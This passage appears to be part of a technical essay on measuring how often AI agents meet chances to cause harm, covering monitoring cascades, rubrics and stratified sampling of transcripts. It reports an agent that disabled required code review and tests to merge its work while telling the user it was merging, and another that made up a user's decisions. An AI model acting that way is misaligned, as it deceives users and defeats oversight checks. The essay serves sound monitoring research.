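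Testing a rubric on 100 random sessions can show whether it flags too much, but reveals little about what it misses. At the 1.9% rate of severe evasion that the study eventually found, 100 random sessions contain about two severe cases on average, and there is a 15% chance that they contain none. If 0.1% of the company's episodes contain an opportunity, there is about a 90% chance that 100 random episodes include none. The company therefore has to collect its test cases deliberately, and it can't use those cases to estimate the rate. It can collect them by running a broad search and labelling the results, or by planting opportunities in trial episodes.

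After several rounds of revision, the researchers added a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as a sceptical verifier. It wrote the best case that the behaviour was absent, weighed that case against the judge's reasoning and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. The verifier examined only severe flags, so it could remove them but not add any. That suits a study whose main aim is to avoid false accusations. If the company used such a verifier when flagging opportunities, some real ones would end up in the unflagged groups, where each is harder to find. The company could instead let the verifier lower an episode's score without clearing it, and have another model argue for an opportunity in a random set of unflagged episodes.

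Transluce classed a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of evasion, a code repository required an approving review and a passing test before anyone could merge changes into the shared version. The agent told the user it was merging, switched off both requirements, merged its work and switched them back on. In a severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

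Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of checks in 1.9%, but agents had the opportunity to oversell in many more sessions. Nearly every session includes some report to the user, which the agent could oversell, so 1.8% is close to a propensity. Many sessions had no check to evade. If a check applied in half of them, agents severely evaded it in 3.8% of those sessions. If it applied in a tenth, they did so in 19%.

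The evasion rubric comes close to measuring the opportunity rate. In its first two steps, the judge lists every process meant to check the agent's work, such as a required review, and decides whether each one applied to the task. If none did, the judge returns "no" and stops. But it also returns "no" when checks applied and the agent respected them all. The yes-or-no fields don't distinguish these two cases, because they record only whether evasion occurred, whether the call was close and whether the case was severe. A field for whether any check applied would have given a model's estimate of the opportunity rate with almost no extra work.

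Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, and without them the rate would be about 1%. The researchers suggest that this user's sessions may have contained explicit rules for code review. If so, the user's caution raised the incident rate by creating review rules that the agent could break.

Transluce's judge also had to treat anything unknown as a "no" when judging severity, which probably makes the severe rates somewhat low. The same default would distort a count of opportunities more, because the unknown there is often whether a password was for a live system. A flagger for opportunities should be able to answer "can't tell", and the company should treat that answer as a raised score.

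### Cascades

Having a strong model read every transcript in full is expensive. A cascade saves money by screening every transcript with a cheap method and sending only some of them on to more expensive methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a cascade that uses activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigating agent, and finally an automated investigation.

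Activation probes are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity instead of reading its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes such probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of its success instead of doing the task. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many potential problems as possible and accepts some false alarms as a result.

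Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Diario TI reports that the reviewer works from the same context the agent had when it acted. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigating agent reads the original agent's whole history to reconstruct what happened, and runs code in an isolated environment when that helps. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person.

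OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Two workloads skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer: reinforcement learning (training by reward) of the most advanced models, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The random 5% is the part of this design most useful for estimating prevalence, because only it allows an estimate of how many problems the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear 100,000 items and the reviewer finds three problems among the 5,000 it receives at random. Each represents 20 among all the cleared items, so the probes missed about 60, not counting any that the reviewer would also miss. With only three cases the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175.

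Losses accumulate as episodes pass through a cascade. If three successive stages catch 95%, 90% and 80% of the relevant episodes that reach them, only 68% pass all three. A company that drew its sample for human review from the episodes that passed would never see the other 32%. It should keep the scores from every stage and draw the sample from the whole month, including the episodes that the first stage ruled out.

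OpenAI built its cascade to raise alarms, and false alarms limit how it can use them. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Many more false flags are acceptable in a flagger that only guides sampling, since each one takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't page anyone at night. Its low-compute first stage should look for live systems and credentials rather than reward hacking, because a probe for reward hacking may not fire when an agent with a production password is simply doing its task.

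### Signals from users and tools

Users' reactions can also point to problems. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user gave an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows without asking or suggesting a backup. The mistake would have been hard to detect from the code alone, without the user's dismay at the lost data.

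The method can find problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but it can also miss most violations, even if the conversations it flags are twice as likely to contain one. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Someone who read only the conversations where sentiment worsened would miss about 82% of all violations.

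The signal is even weaker for opportunities. When an agent leaves a database alone, the user has nothing to be upset about and probably never learns that the database was at risk. A user may even be annoyed because the agent declined to do something dangerous.

Signs of access are more useful, and software can find many of them without a language model. It can search tool results for text in the format of a password or access key, match server addresses against a list of live systems, and note where an agent ran with its permission checks off. These searches need little enough computing power to run on every episode. They will miss an opportunity described only in ordinary prose, such as the confidential price in the supplier email, so they work best alongside the flagger. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several detection methods in parallel and reading the cases where they disagree.

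### Why scanning everything does not replace a sample

Having people read 2,000 transcripts may seem pointless if a model can read all million. This objection gets stronger as models improve. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 detected misalignment better than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which did better than o1. A model also doesn't get tired partway through a long log, as a person may.

A full scan does remove sampling error, because it leaves no episode out. What it gives, though, is the share of episodes that the flagger flags:

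share flagged = recall × opportunity rate + false positive rate × (1 − opportunity rate)

This equals the opportunity rate only if the false flags happen to be exactly as numerous as the missed opportunities. The company's flagger flagged 10,000 episodes, or 1%. Very different months could have produced that number:

| Episodes with an opportunity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
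|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The true rate could be 0.1%, 1% or 2%, and the company can't determine which from the scan alone. The flagger's errors cancel out only if there are 10,000 opportunities, and even then it misses half of them.

A much better flagger would still have this problem. Suppose 1,000 out of a million episodes contain an opportunity, and the flagger catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag 950 episodes correctly and 999 wrongly, so the share flagged will be almost twice the true rate. The errors would cancel only if the false positive rate were about 1 in 20,000. The company could correct the flag rate if it knew the flagger's recall and false positive rate, but it needs people to review a sample that includes unflagged episodes to measure those.

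Human reviewers make mistakes too, and on some transcripts the model may be more accurate. That is a reason to examine their disagreements, and possibly to show reviewers the model's reasoning after they have recorded their own verdicts. The model's verdicts still need to be compared with the reviewers', because nobody can otherwise know which are more accurate.

A full scan is still worth doing because it can find individual incidents that need a response, and it gives every episode a score that can guide the sampling. But when opportunities are rare, even a constant error rate can nearly hide a change in how often they occur. Suppose the company had 1,000 opportunities this month, as in the first row of the table, and has 2,000 next month, with the flagger and the total traffic unchanged. Opportunities would double, but flags would rise only 8%, from 10,000 to about 10,800. A rise in the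 false positive rate from 0.92% to 1.00% would have the same effect on the number of flags, and a change of model could easily cause one. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the related models Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the prompt for Sol.

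## Dividing the traffic into strata and sharing out the reviews

The flagger's scores are too unreliable for counting opportunities, but they can help the company better choose which 2,000 transcripts people read. In stratified sampling, the company divides its episodes into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It then weights each stratum's opportunity rate by its share of the traffic. The three score groups in the worked example can serve as strata.

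An opinion poll shows why stratifying helps. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, a statistical assessment of how YouTube measures views of rule-breaking videos, gives an example in which 90% of a population belongs to group A, where support is 5%, and 10% belongs to group B, where support is 50%. Overall support is 9.5%. A random sample of 200 people would contain about 20 from group B, but could easily contain 16 or 25. That difference alone moves the estimate from 8.6% to 10.6%, even if the people sampled from each group match their group perfectly. A pollster who knows the group sizes can remove this source of error by fixing the number of people sampled from each group. Meta's *prevalence metric* uses stratified samples for some types of rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, drawing more heavily on views that are more likely to contain a violation.

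### Weighting the results

Suppose the company's reviewers read 600 flagged episodes, 600 with a raised score and 800 with a low score, each set drawn at random from its stratum. They find 392 opportunities:

| Stratum | Episodes | Reviews | Opportunities found | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 600 | 360 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 90,000 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 4,500 |
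| Unflagged, low score | 900,000 | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 2,250 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 392 | | 12,750 |

Write W for a stratum's share of the traffic and p for the share of its reviewed episodes that contain an opportunity. The stratified estimate is the sum of W × p over the strata:

0.01 × 60% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.25% = 1.275%

The unweighted share, 392 out of 2,000, is 19.6%. This is about fifteen times too high because the reviewers read 6% of the flagged episodes but less than 0.1% of the low-score ones. These rates are the inclusion probabilities, the known chance that a given episode enters the sample. The inverse of an episode's inclusion probability is its design weight, the number of episodes it represents. A reviewed episode represents about 17 episodes in the flagged stratum, 150 in the raised-score stratum and 1,125 in the low-score stratum. Adding up the design weights of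 the 392 finds gives 12,750 again.

Weighting can change an estimate considerably. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that people install to extend an agent. It oversampled skills with bundled scripts and rare kinds of flaw. In the sample, 38.7% of skills had a flaw, but the weighted estimate for all skills was 27.3%. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), one stratum makes up 3.6% of the population but a third of the sample, so the paper requires every average across strata to be labeled as weighted or unweighted.

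### Where the uncertainty comes from

The standard error is the typical size of the gap between an estimate and the true value that results from the luck of the draw. Its square is the variance. For a stratum with N episodes, of which reviewers read n, the contribution to the variance is:

W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

The company draws each stratum's sample independently, so the variance of the whole estimate is the sum of these terms. The factor 1 − n/N is there because episodes already read are no longer uncertain. It makes almost no difference here, so the figures below leave it out.

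| Stratum | Standard error of its total, in episodes | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 1% |
| Unflagged, raised score | 801 | 20% |
| Unflagged, low score | 1,589 | 79% |
| All | 1,791 | 100% |

The overall standard error is 1,791 episodes, or 0.18 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a standard error of 0.25 points. The stratified sample's effective sample size is about 3,900, which is how large a simple random sample the company would need to get the same standard error.

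The low-score stratum accounts for 79% of the variance, but the reviews found only two cases there. One case more or fewer would have changed the month's estimated total by 1,125 episodes. If the true rate in that stratum is 0.25%, there is a 13.5% chance that 800 reviews would find no cases. The formula would then give zero variance for the stratum and an overall standard error of only 0.08 percentage points, even though the estimate would be too low. An exact confidence interval is safer for counts this small.

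### Choosing the strata

The company can stratify on anything it knows about every episode before drawing the sample, including the flagger's score, the tools the agent had, its permission level and the product it worked in. The best strata group episodes with similar chances of containing an opportunity.

Permission records can be especially useful because they are direct evidence for the access test. Suppose 300,000 of the 900,000 low-score episodes came from agents with read-only access, which could not have destroyed production data. All the opportunities in that stratum would then be in the other 600,000. Separating the two groups would reduce the standard error from 0.155 points to about 0.14, if the reviews were shared out in the best way. The company should still read a few dozen of the read-only episodes, because a permission record can be wrong.

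Stratifying by product guarantees some reviews for a small product that a random draw might miss. But each added variable multiplies the number of strata, so three score groups, three permission levels and four products make 36 strata, with an average of 56 reviews each. The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025) require at least two reviews in every stratum, because one review can't show how much episodes in the stratum vary. Two reviews are still far too few to be useful when opportunities are rare.

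How much strata help depends on the scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on datasets in which people had already labelled every item, so they could compare each sample's estimate with the true answer. In eight comparisons based on people's preferences between chatbot responses, sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) 7% to 62% higher than sampling the same number of items with them. But with only 100 labels, dividing each of four task groups into five score bands gave a lower error than dividing it into ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each.

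### Poor strata and missing strata

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the scores at random among the items, and the advantage of stratifying disappeared. Useless scores do not bias the estimate, however, because a random draw from any stratum gives the right rate for that stratum on average. The company knows how many episodes each stratum contains, so the weighted sum of these rates is also right on average.

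Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, checked this with models' stated confidence in their own answers. On one benchmark, some models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by up to 59.6 points. On another, they used GPT-5.5's confidence to form strata and simulated 5,000 audits for each sampling plan, and the estimates of the model's accuracy had almost no bias.

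Poor strata can still make the estimate noisier. If the company's flagger had assigned scores at random, all three strata would have the same rate, 1.275%. The plan of 600, 600 and 800 reviews would then have a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, worse than the 0.25 of a simple random sample, because it would put 60% of the reviews into a tenth of the traffic. Proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the traffic, does about as well as a simple random sample even when the flagger is useless.

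Leaving out a stratum does bias the estimate. Suppose the true total is 12,750 and the company spends all 2,000 reviews on flagged episodes. It would estimate about 6,000 opportunities, with a standard error of only about 100, and miss more than half of the total. If it also reviewed the raised-score stratum but skipped the low-score one, it would estimate about 10,500. The best split of 2,000 reviews between those two strata would give a standard error of about 550 episodes, so the estimate would typically fall four standard errors short of the truth. More reviews in the same two strata would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

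### Neyman allocation

The company can reduce its standard error without reading more transcripts by moving reviews from the flagged stratum to the low-score one. One extra review in a stratum lowers the variance by about W² × p(1 − p) / n². Under the plan of 600, 600 and 800, an extra low-score review lowers it 47 times as much as an extra flagged one. The gain shrinks as the low-score sample grows, and moving reviews stops helping once an extra review would lower the variance by the same amount in every stratum.

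At that point, W² × p(1 − p) / n² is equal in every stratum. Taking the square root shows that n must be proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, a measure of how much episodes in the stratum differ from one another. It is largest when half of them contain an opportunity and zero when all or none do. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

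| Stratum | Episodes | Standard deviation | Episodes × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 0.490 | 4,899 | 141 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 90,000 | 0.218 | 19,615 | 565 |
| Unflagged, low score | 900,000 | 0.050 | 44,944 | 1,294 |

The standard error falls to 0.155 points. Matching the original plan's 0.18 would take only about 1,500 reviews allocated this way. Other ways of sharing out 2,000 reviews fall in between:

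| Plan | Flagged | Raised score | Low score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 180 | about 1,800 | 0.25 |
| Proportional | 20 | 180 | 1,800 | 0.21 |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.19 |
| The company's plan | 600 | 600 | 800 | 0.18 |
| Neyman | 141 | 565 | 1,294 | 0.155 |

Equal allocation does better than proportional allocation on the company's traffic because the smaller strata contain most of the opportunities. The order can reverse on other data. With 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers, Choi and colleagues found a typical error of 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Most of the answers fell into one high-confidence stratum, so equal allocation put too many labels in strata too small to affect the estimate much.

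The Neyman figures depend on the rate in the low-score stratum, which the company has estimated from only two cases. The best plan would assign about 900 reviews to that stratum if the true rate there were 0.05%, and about 1,550 if it were 0.9%. Either way, the low-score stratum gets the most reviews, so the company can safely shift reviews toward it without relying on the exact numbers.

Avoiding this problem by calculating the standard deviations from the flagger's own confidence can make the estimate less accurate. Liu and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on 19 question-answering systems, estimating the share of each system's answers that its cited evidence supported. Compared with proportional allocation, the shortcut's effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, almost all the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, although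 people judged only 77% of the answers there to be supported. The formula therefore treated those outcomes as nearly certain and cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5.

### Reading for a rate and reading for cases

Neyman allocation assigns 65% of the reviews to transcripts that look harmless, even though only about one in 400 such transcripts contains an opportunity for harm. The company learns from these reviews how much this stratum, the largest, can contribute to the total. An error in its rate changes the total 90 times as much as the same error in the flagged stratum's rate.

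Reading flagged episodes is more useful when the aim is to collect cases, for instance to improve the rubric or to study what agents do when they have an opportunity to do harm. Reading 2,000 flagged episodes would yield about 1,200 opportunities, compared with about 116 under Neyman allocation. The company's plan yields 392, with a somewhat larger standard error than Neyman allocation would give, which is a reasonable compromise for a team that needs both a rate and examples.

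Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) needed cases to test language-model scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, they estimated that finding 100 confirmed flaws by reading transcripts at random would take about 1,000 transcripts, even if 10% contained a flaw. They instead aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results by the inverse of the selection probabilities. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed flaws.

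Someone who only wants to find cases can choose transcripts without known selection probabilities. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit, met tool errors or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Transcripts chosen this way cannot be used to estimate a rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, computes every rate that describes the traffic from a proportional stratum alone and uses enriched strata to get enough examples for comparisons.

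### When some transcripts take longer to read

So far, every review has counted the same regardless of how long it takes, but reviewers' time often limits how many transcripts they can review. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgments on agents' work, annotators took about 20 minutes per transcript on one benchmark and 30 on another, where agents wrote code. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an earlier project in which the first reading took 35 minutes on average and four rounds of checking brought the total to about 115 minutes. At 30 minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours.

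When reviews cost more in some strata than in others, the number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost per review. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the documentation for a widely used statistics program, gives this formula for optimal allocation. Because of the square root, a stratum whose transcripts take four times as long to read gets half as many reviews as it otherwise would. If they take 30 minutes instead of 20, it gets only about a fifth fewer.

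Suppose that low-score episodes take 10 minutes each to review and the others take 40. The plan of 600, 600 and 800 reviews then takes 933 hours. In the same time, the rule that adjusts for review time allows about 146 flagged, 584 raised-score and 2,678 low-score reviews, with a standard error of 0.126 points. Ordinary Neyman proportions would do nearly as well, with a standard error of 0.133 points. Most of the gain comes from reviewing more low-score episodes, which works only if ten minutes is enough to find an opportunity. Under the original plan, missing one opportunity in the low-score stratum would remove 1,125 episodes from the estimated total.

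### Starting without knowing the rates

Neyman allocation requires the rates that the company is trying to estimate. The simplest solution is for the company to use last month's rates instead, so that it can set the allocation before anyone reads this month's transcripts. If a new model has changed the rates since then, the allocation will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

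In the first month, the company can run a pilot, a small sample that guides the rest of the reading. Suppose reviewers read 100 episodes from each stratum and find 60, 5 and 0 opportunities, with the 0 in the low-score stratum. If the true rate in that stratum is 0.25%, there is a 78% chance of finding none. If the company put these results directly into the Neyman formula, that stratum would have a standard deviation of zero, so it would get no further reviews and 90% of the traffic would go almost unread.

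Experimenters face the same problem when they divide participants between a treatment and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022) showed in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that using a small pilot this way can give a noisier result than an even split, especially when outcomes are usually similar but occasionally extreme, as they are with rare opportunities. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) proposes moving away from an even split only as far as the pilot's evidence justifies. Yamin's rule of thumb for the pilot's size in two-group experiments is the total sample raised to the power of two-thirds, which would be about 160 of the company's 2,000 reviews. With those 160 spread over three strata, reviewers would probably find no opportunities in the low-score one.

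Choi and colleagues prevent zero estimates by adding half a case to the count and one to the number of reviews. In the low-score stratum, that turns 0 out of 100 into 0.5 out of 101, or about 0.5%. Of the remaining 1,700 reviews, the flagged stratum would then get 93, the raised-score stratum 392 and the low-score stratum 1,215, which is close to the ideal proportions. Their experiments used only ten pilot labels per stratum, which would be too few here. If ten low-score episodes contained no opportunity, the adjusted rate would be 4.5%, eighteen times the true rate. If the raised-score pilot also found nothing, the low-score stratum would get 89% of the remaining reviews. The standard error would then be about 0.20 percentage points, worse than under the original plan.

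If the company simply pools the pilot with the later reviews, the estimated rate will be too low on average. When the pilot finds no opportunities in the low-score stratum, the company does fewer further reviews there, so the pilot's zero keeps more weight in the average. When the pilot happens to find one, the company does more reviews there, which dilute it. Liu and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.83 points from pooling in their tests.

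Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by counting the pilot's finds without scaling them up and estimating the rest of the stratum from the later reviews alone. In a stratum of 900,000 episodes, the 100 pilot reviews then have almost no effect on the estimate, and the company's standard error would be about 0.17 points. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that averages this estimate with the pilot's own rate, using weights chosen before the pilot. With weights based on the plan of 600, 600 and 800, the standard error would be about 0.16 points. *TS-Neyman* (2026) replaces the single pilot with an algorithm that updates its estimates of each stratum's variability as results arrive.

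### A stratified study of oversight directives

Sanko and Tian (2026) used many of these methods in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, a large study of how often agent skills contain lines that loosen human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without approval. They started with 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub and split them into units, each a sentence, bullet point, table cell or line of code. They then used 36 phrase patterns, such as "without asking", to pick out 817,479 distinct candidate units for closer study.

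The patterns fell into eight categories, whose sizes ranged from 5,266 units to about 247,000. A simple random sample of 1,600 units would have included only about ten from the smallest. Some units matched several categories, but strata cannot overlap, so Sanko and Tian assigned each unit to the rarest category it matched. This kept the common categories from taking units from the rare ones.

A few large repositories contained many nearly identical lines, so the researchers kept at most two distinct units per repository in each stratum, which left 370,285 units. They then drew roughly equal numbers from each stratum, 1,600 in all, and weighted the results by the strata's sizes. They estimated that 13.3% of the units loosened oversight (95% interval 11.7% to 15.0%) and that 36.4% tightened it. Sampling the strata equally made sense because the researchers also wanted to compare categories,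 and loosening was much more common among units that matched permission-flag phrases (42.7%) than overall. The weighted results apply only to those 370,285 units, in which large repositories count for less than they do on GitHub.

The researchers also trained a classifier to label every unit in the frame. Its labels gave a loosening rate of 10.3%, which is below the interval from the human sample. Most of the gap arose because the classifier missed more loosening directives than it falsely flagged.

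To estimate how often agents might encounter such lines, Sanko and Tian had to count copies as well. The 500 most-copied units accounted for 15.3% of all occurrences, but only three of them were in the sample. They therefore labelled all 500 as a take-all stratum, in which every unit has an inclusion probability of 1 and so adds no sampling error. With copies counted, 15.0% of occurrences loosened oversight. A company could likewise review every episode in a small set it considers too important to sample, such as those in which an agent ran with administrator rights on a live system.

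Units that matched none of the 36 patterns could not enter the main sample. Sanko and Tian checked this gap by taking 250 random skills and labelling a stratified sample of 319 units from them. They estimated that the patterns caught only 32% of loosening directives, with an interval from 14% to 75%. A single unit with a design weight of 28 accounted for much of the shortfall, and the estimate would have been 61% without it. The 13.3% therefore applies only to units that matched a pattern, and the corresponding count of about 49,000 loosening directives is a lower bound.

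## Drawing episodes in proportion to a risk score

Within a stratum, every episode has the same chance of selection. The company's low-score group might contain some episodes that the flagger scored 1 out of 100 and others that it scored 15, and those scored 15 are probably more likely to contain an opportunity. Sampling with unequal probabilities can use that difference by giving each episode a chance of selection that rises with its score.

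Survey statisticians often use the method for populations whose members differ in size. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* give the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. A simple random sample would contain mostly small firms, but large firms heavily influence the total, so it helps to draw them more often. The plain average of such a sample is too high, so the estimate has to correct for that.

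### Dividing by the selection probability

Two formulas make the correction. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for sampling with replacement, in which the same episode can come up more than once:

estimated total = (1/n) × the sum of y/p over the n draws

Here y is 1 if the episode contains an opportunity and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the episode's chance of selection on any one draw. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from 1952, works with or without replacement and counts each sampled episode once:

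estimated total = the sum of y/π over the sampled episodes

Here π is the inclusion probability. The opportunity rate is either total divided by the number of episodes in the month. The company used the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, with only three values of π, when it added up the design weights of its 392 finds.

To see why the division removes the bias, let I be 1 if an episode is sampled and 0 if it isn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is the sum of I × y/π over all million episodes, since unsampled episodes add nothing. Over repeated samples, I averages π, so the estimate averages the sum of π × y/π. The πs cancel, which leaves the sum of y, the true number of episodes with an opportunity.

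The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is also unbiased. Each draw picks a given episode with probability p and contributes y/p, so its expected value is the sum of p × y/p over all episodes, which is the true total. Averaging n draws doesn't change that expected value.

The proof holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as every episode's probability of being drawn is known and greater than zero. An episode that can never enter the sample drops out of the sum. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, see the historical importance of the two results in showing that unequal chances still allow an unbiased estimate under these conditions.

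### A find that stands for 5,000 episodes

An unbiased estimate can still be very poor. If the company draws 2,000 of 1,000,000 episodes, an episode with the average chance of selection stands for 500. Suppose it draws flagged episodes at 45 times the average probability, episodes with a raised score at about 5 times the average, and low-score episodes at a tenth of the average. An opportunity in a flagged episode then stands for about 11 episodes, and one in a low-score episode stands for 5,000.

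If the company's earlier estimates are right, the month has 12,750 episodes with an opportunity, of which 2,250 have a low score. Only about 180 of the 2,000 draws are low-score episodes, and there is a 64% chance that none of them contains an opportunity. If none does, the estimate is around 10,500. Finding one raises it to about 15,500, and finding two raises it to about 20,500. Over many months the estimates would average 12,750, but few would be close to that. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for a simple random sample.

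The company can fix this by drawing half of its sample from the whole month with equal probability and the other half in proportion to risk score. Every episode then has at least half the average probability of being drawn, so no episode it finds can count as more than 1,000 episodes in the estimate.

| | Score alone | Half uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reviews: flagged, raised, low | 900, 920, 180 | 460, 550, 990 |
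| Episodes one find stands for | 11, 98, 5,000 | 22, 164, 909 |
| Expected finds | 586 | 306 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The floor nearly halves the number of opportunities that reviewers find, but it also halves the standard error. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) gives the general rule that a uniform share of α limits every weight to 1/α times its value under uniform sampling. The uniform share also limits the damage from bad scores. With a share of one half, the company's standard error can't exceed 0.36 points however misleading the flagger is, because the uniform half alone would achieve that.

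Drawing too large a share of the sample uniformly loses some of the benefit of good risk scores, but the share doesn't need to be exact. In the company's case the best uniform share is about two-thirds, and anything between a half and three-quarters gives a standard error of 0.16 to 0.17 points. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested mixtures of this kind in a simulation. When the non-uniform part of the mixture concentrated on the cases where a model was least certain, the median uniform share chosen was 75%.

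The company should fix the split at 1,000 draws of each kind. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) points out that drawing a fixed number from each component does at least as well as leaving the split to chance. The 1,000 uniform draws also form an ordinary random sample, so the company can use them to roughly estimate the rate without using the flagger.

Capping the weights after the draw would also make the estimates steadier, but it would bias them downward. If the company drew by score alone and then counted each find that represents 5,000 episodes as 1,000, its estimates would average 10,950 instead of 12,750. The floor avoids this bias because it changes the selection probabilities.

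### Why strict proportion is too steep

Selecting firms with probability proportional to size works well for estimating job openings because openings rise roughly with size, so y/p, a firm's openings divided by its selection probability, is nearly the same for every firm. An episode either contains an opportunity (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), so y/p can't be nearly constant across episodes, and sampling in strict proportion to the risk score loses this advantage.

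Let c be the chance that an episode contains an opportunity, given its score, and let p be its selection probability. The variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate depends on p only through the sum of c/p over all episodes. This sum is the same whether p is proportional to c or uniform. So even with a perfectly calibrated score, sampling in proportion to it would give the company the same standard error as a simple random sample, 0.25 points. The company would find about 600 opportunities instead of 26, but the large weights on those in low-scoring episodes would cancel any gain in precision from finding more.

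The sum is smallest when p is proportional to the square root of c. The company would then draw flagged episodes at about 11 times the average probability, raised-score episodes at 3 times and low-score episodes at 0.7 times, which gives a standard error of 0.16 points. The half-uniform design gets close to this because its floor also makes the probabilities less unequal.

### Pinterest's daily sample

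The closest documented production system measures content rather than agents. Pinterest uses it to estimate what share of each day's views went to posts that broke a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The system samples posts, has a language model label them, and weights the results. By the time of the paper, it had run daily for over a year across several policies.

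Each post gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the post received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. With both at zero, every post has the same chance. In production Pinterest sets both to one, so doubling a post's views doubles its weight, and doubling its score roughly doubles it. The small constant ε gives posts with scores near zero some chance of selection, and a post with no score gets a substitute such as the day's median. Pinterest uses the scores only to select posts, not to label them.

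For agents, C depends on what the company wants to estimate. For the opportunity rate per episode, C is 1 because each episode happened once, and ν has no effect. For the share of agents' working hours spent in episodes with an opportunity, C is the length of the episode. The score s comes from the flagger, and an episode that the flagger failed to read needs a substitute score, as an unscored post does.

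The company would need a much larger ε than Pinterest's. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, ε is one in a million, which keeps every post eligible but barely limits the weights. Setting ε equal to the average of s^γ over the month's episodes divides half the selection probability equally among those episodes.

#### Drawing from a stream

Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which draws the sample in one pass without first holding the day's tens of millions of posts in memory. For each post, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(U)/w, where w is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest keys, so posts with larger weights are more likely to be sampled. Once the sample is full, a new post replaces the kept post with the largest key if the new post's key is smaller.

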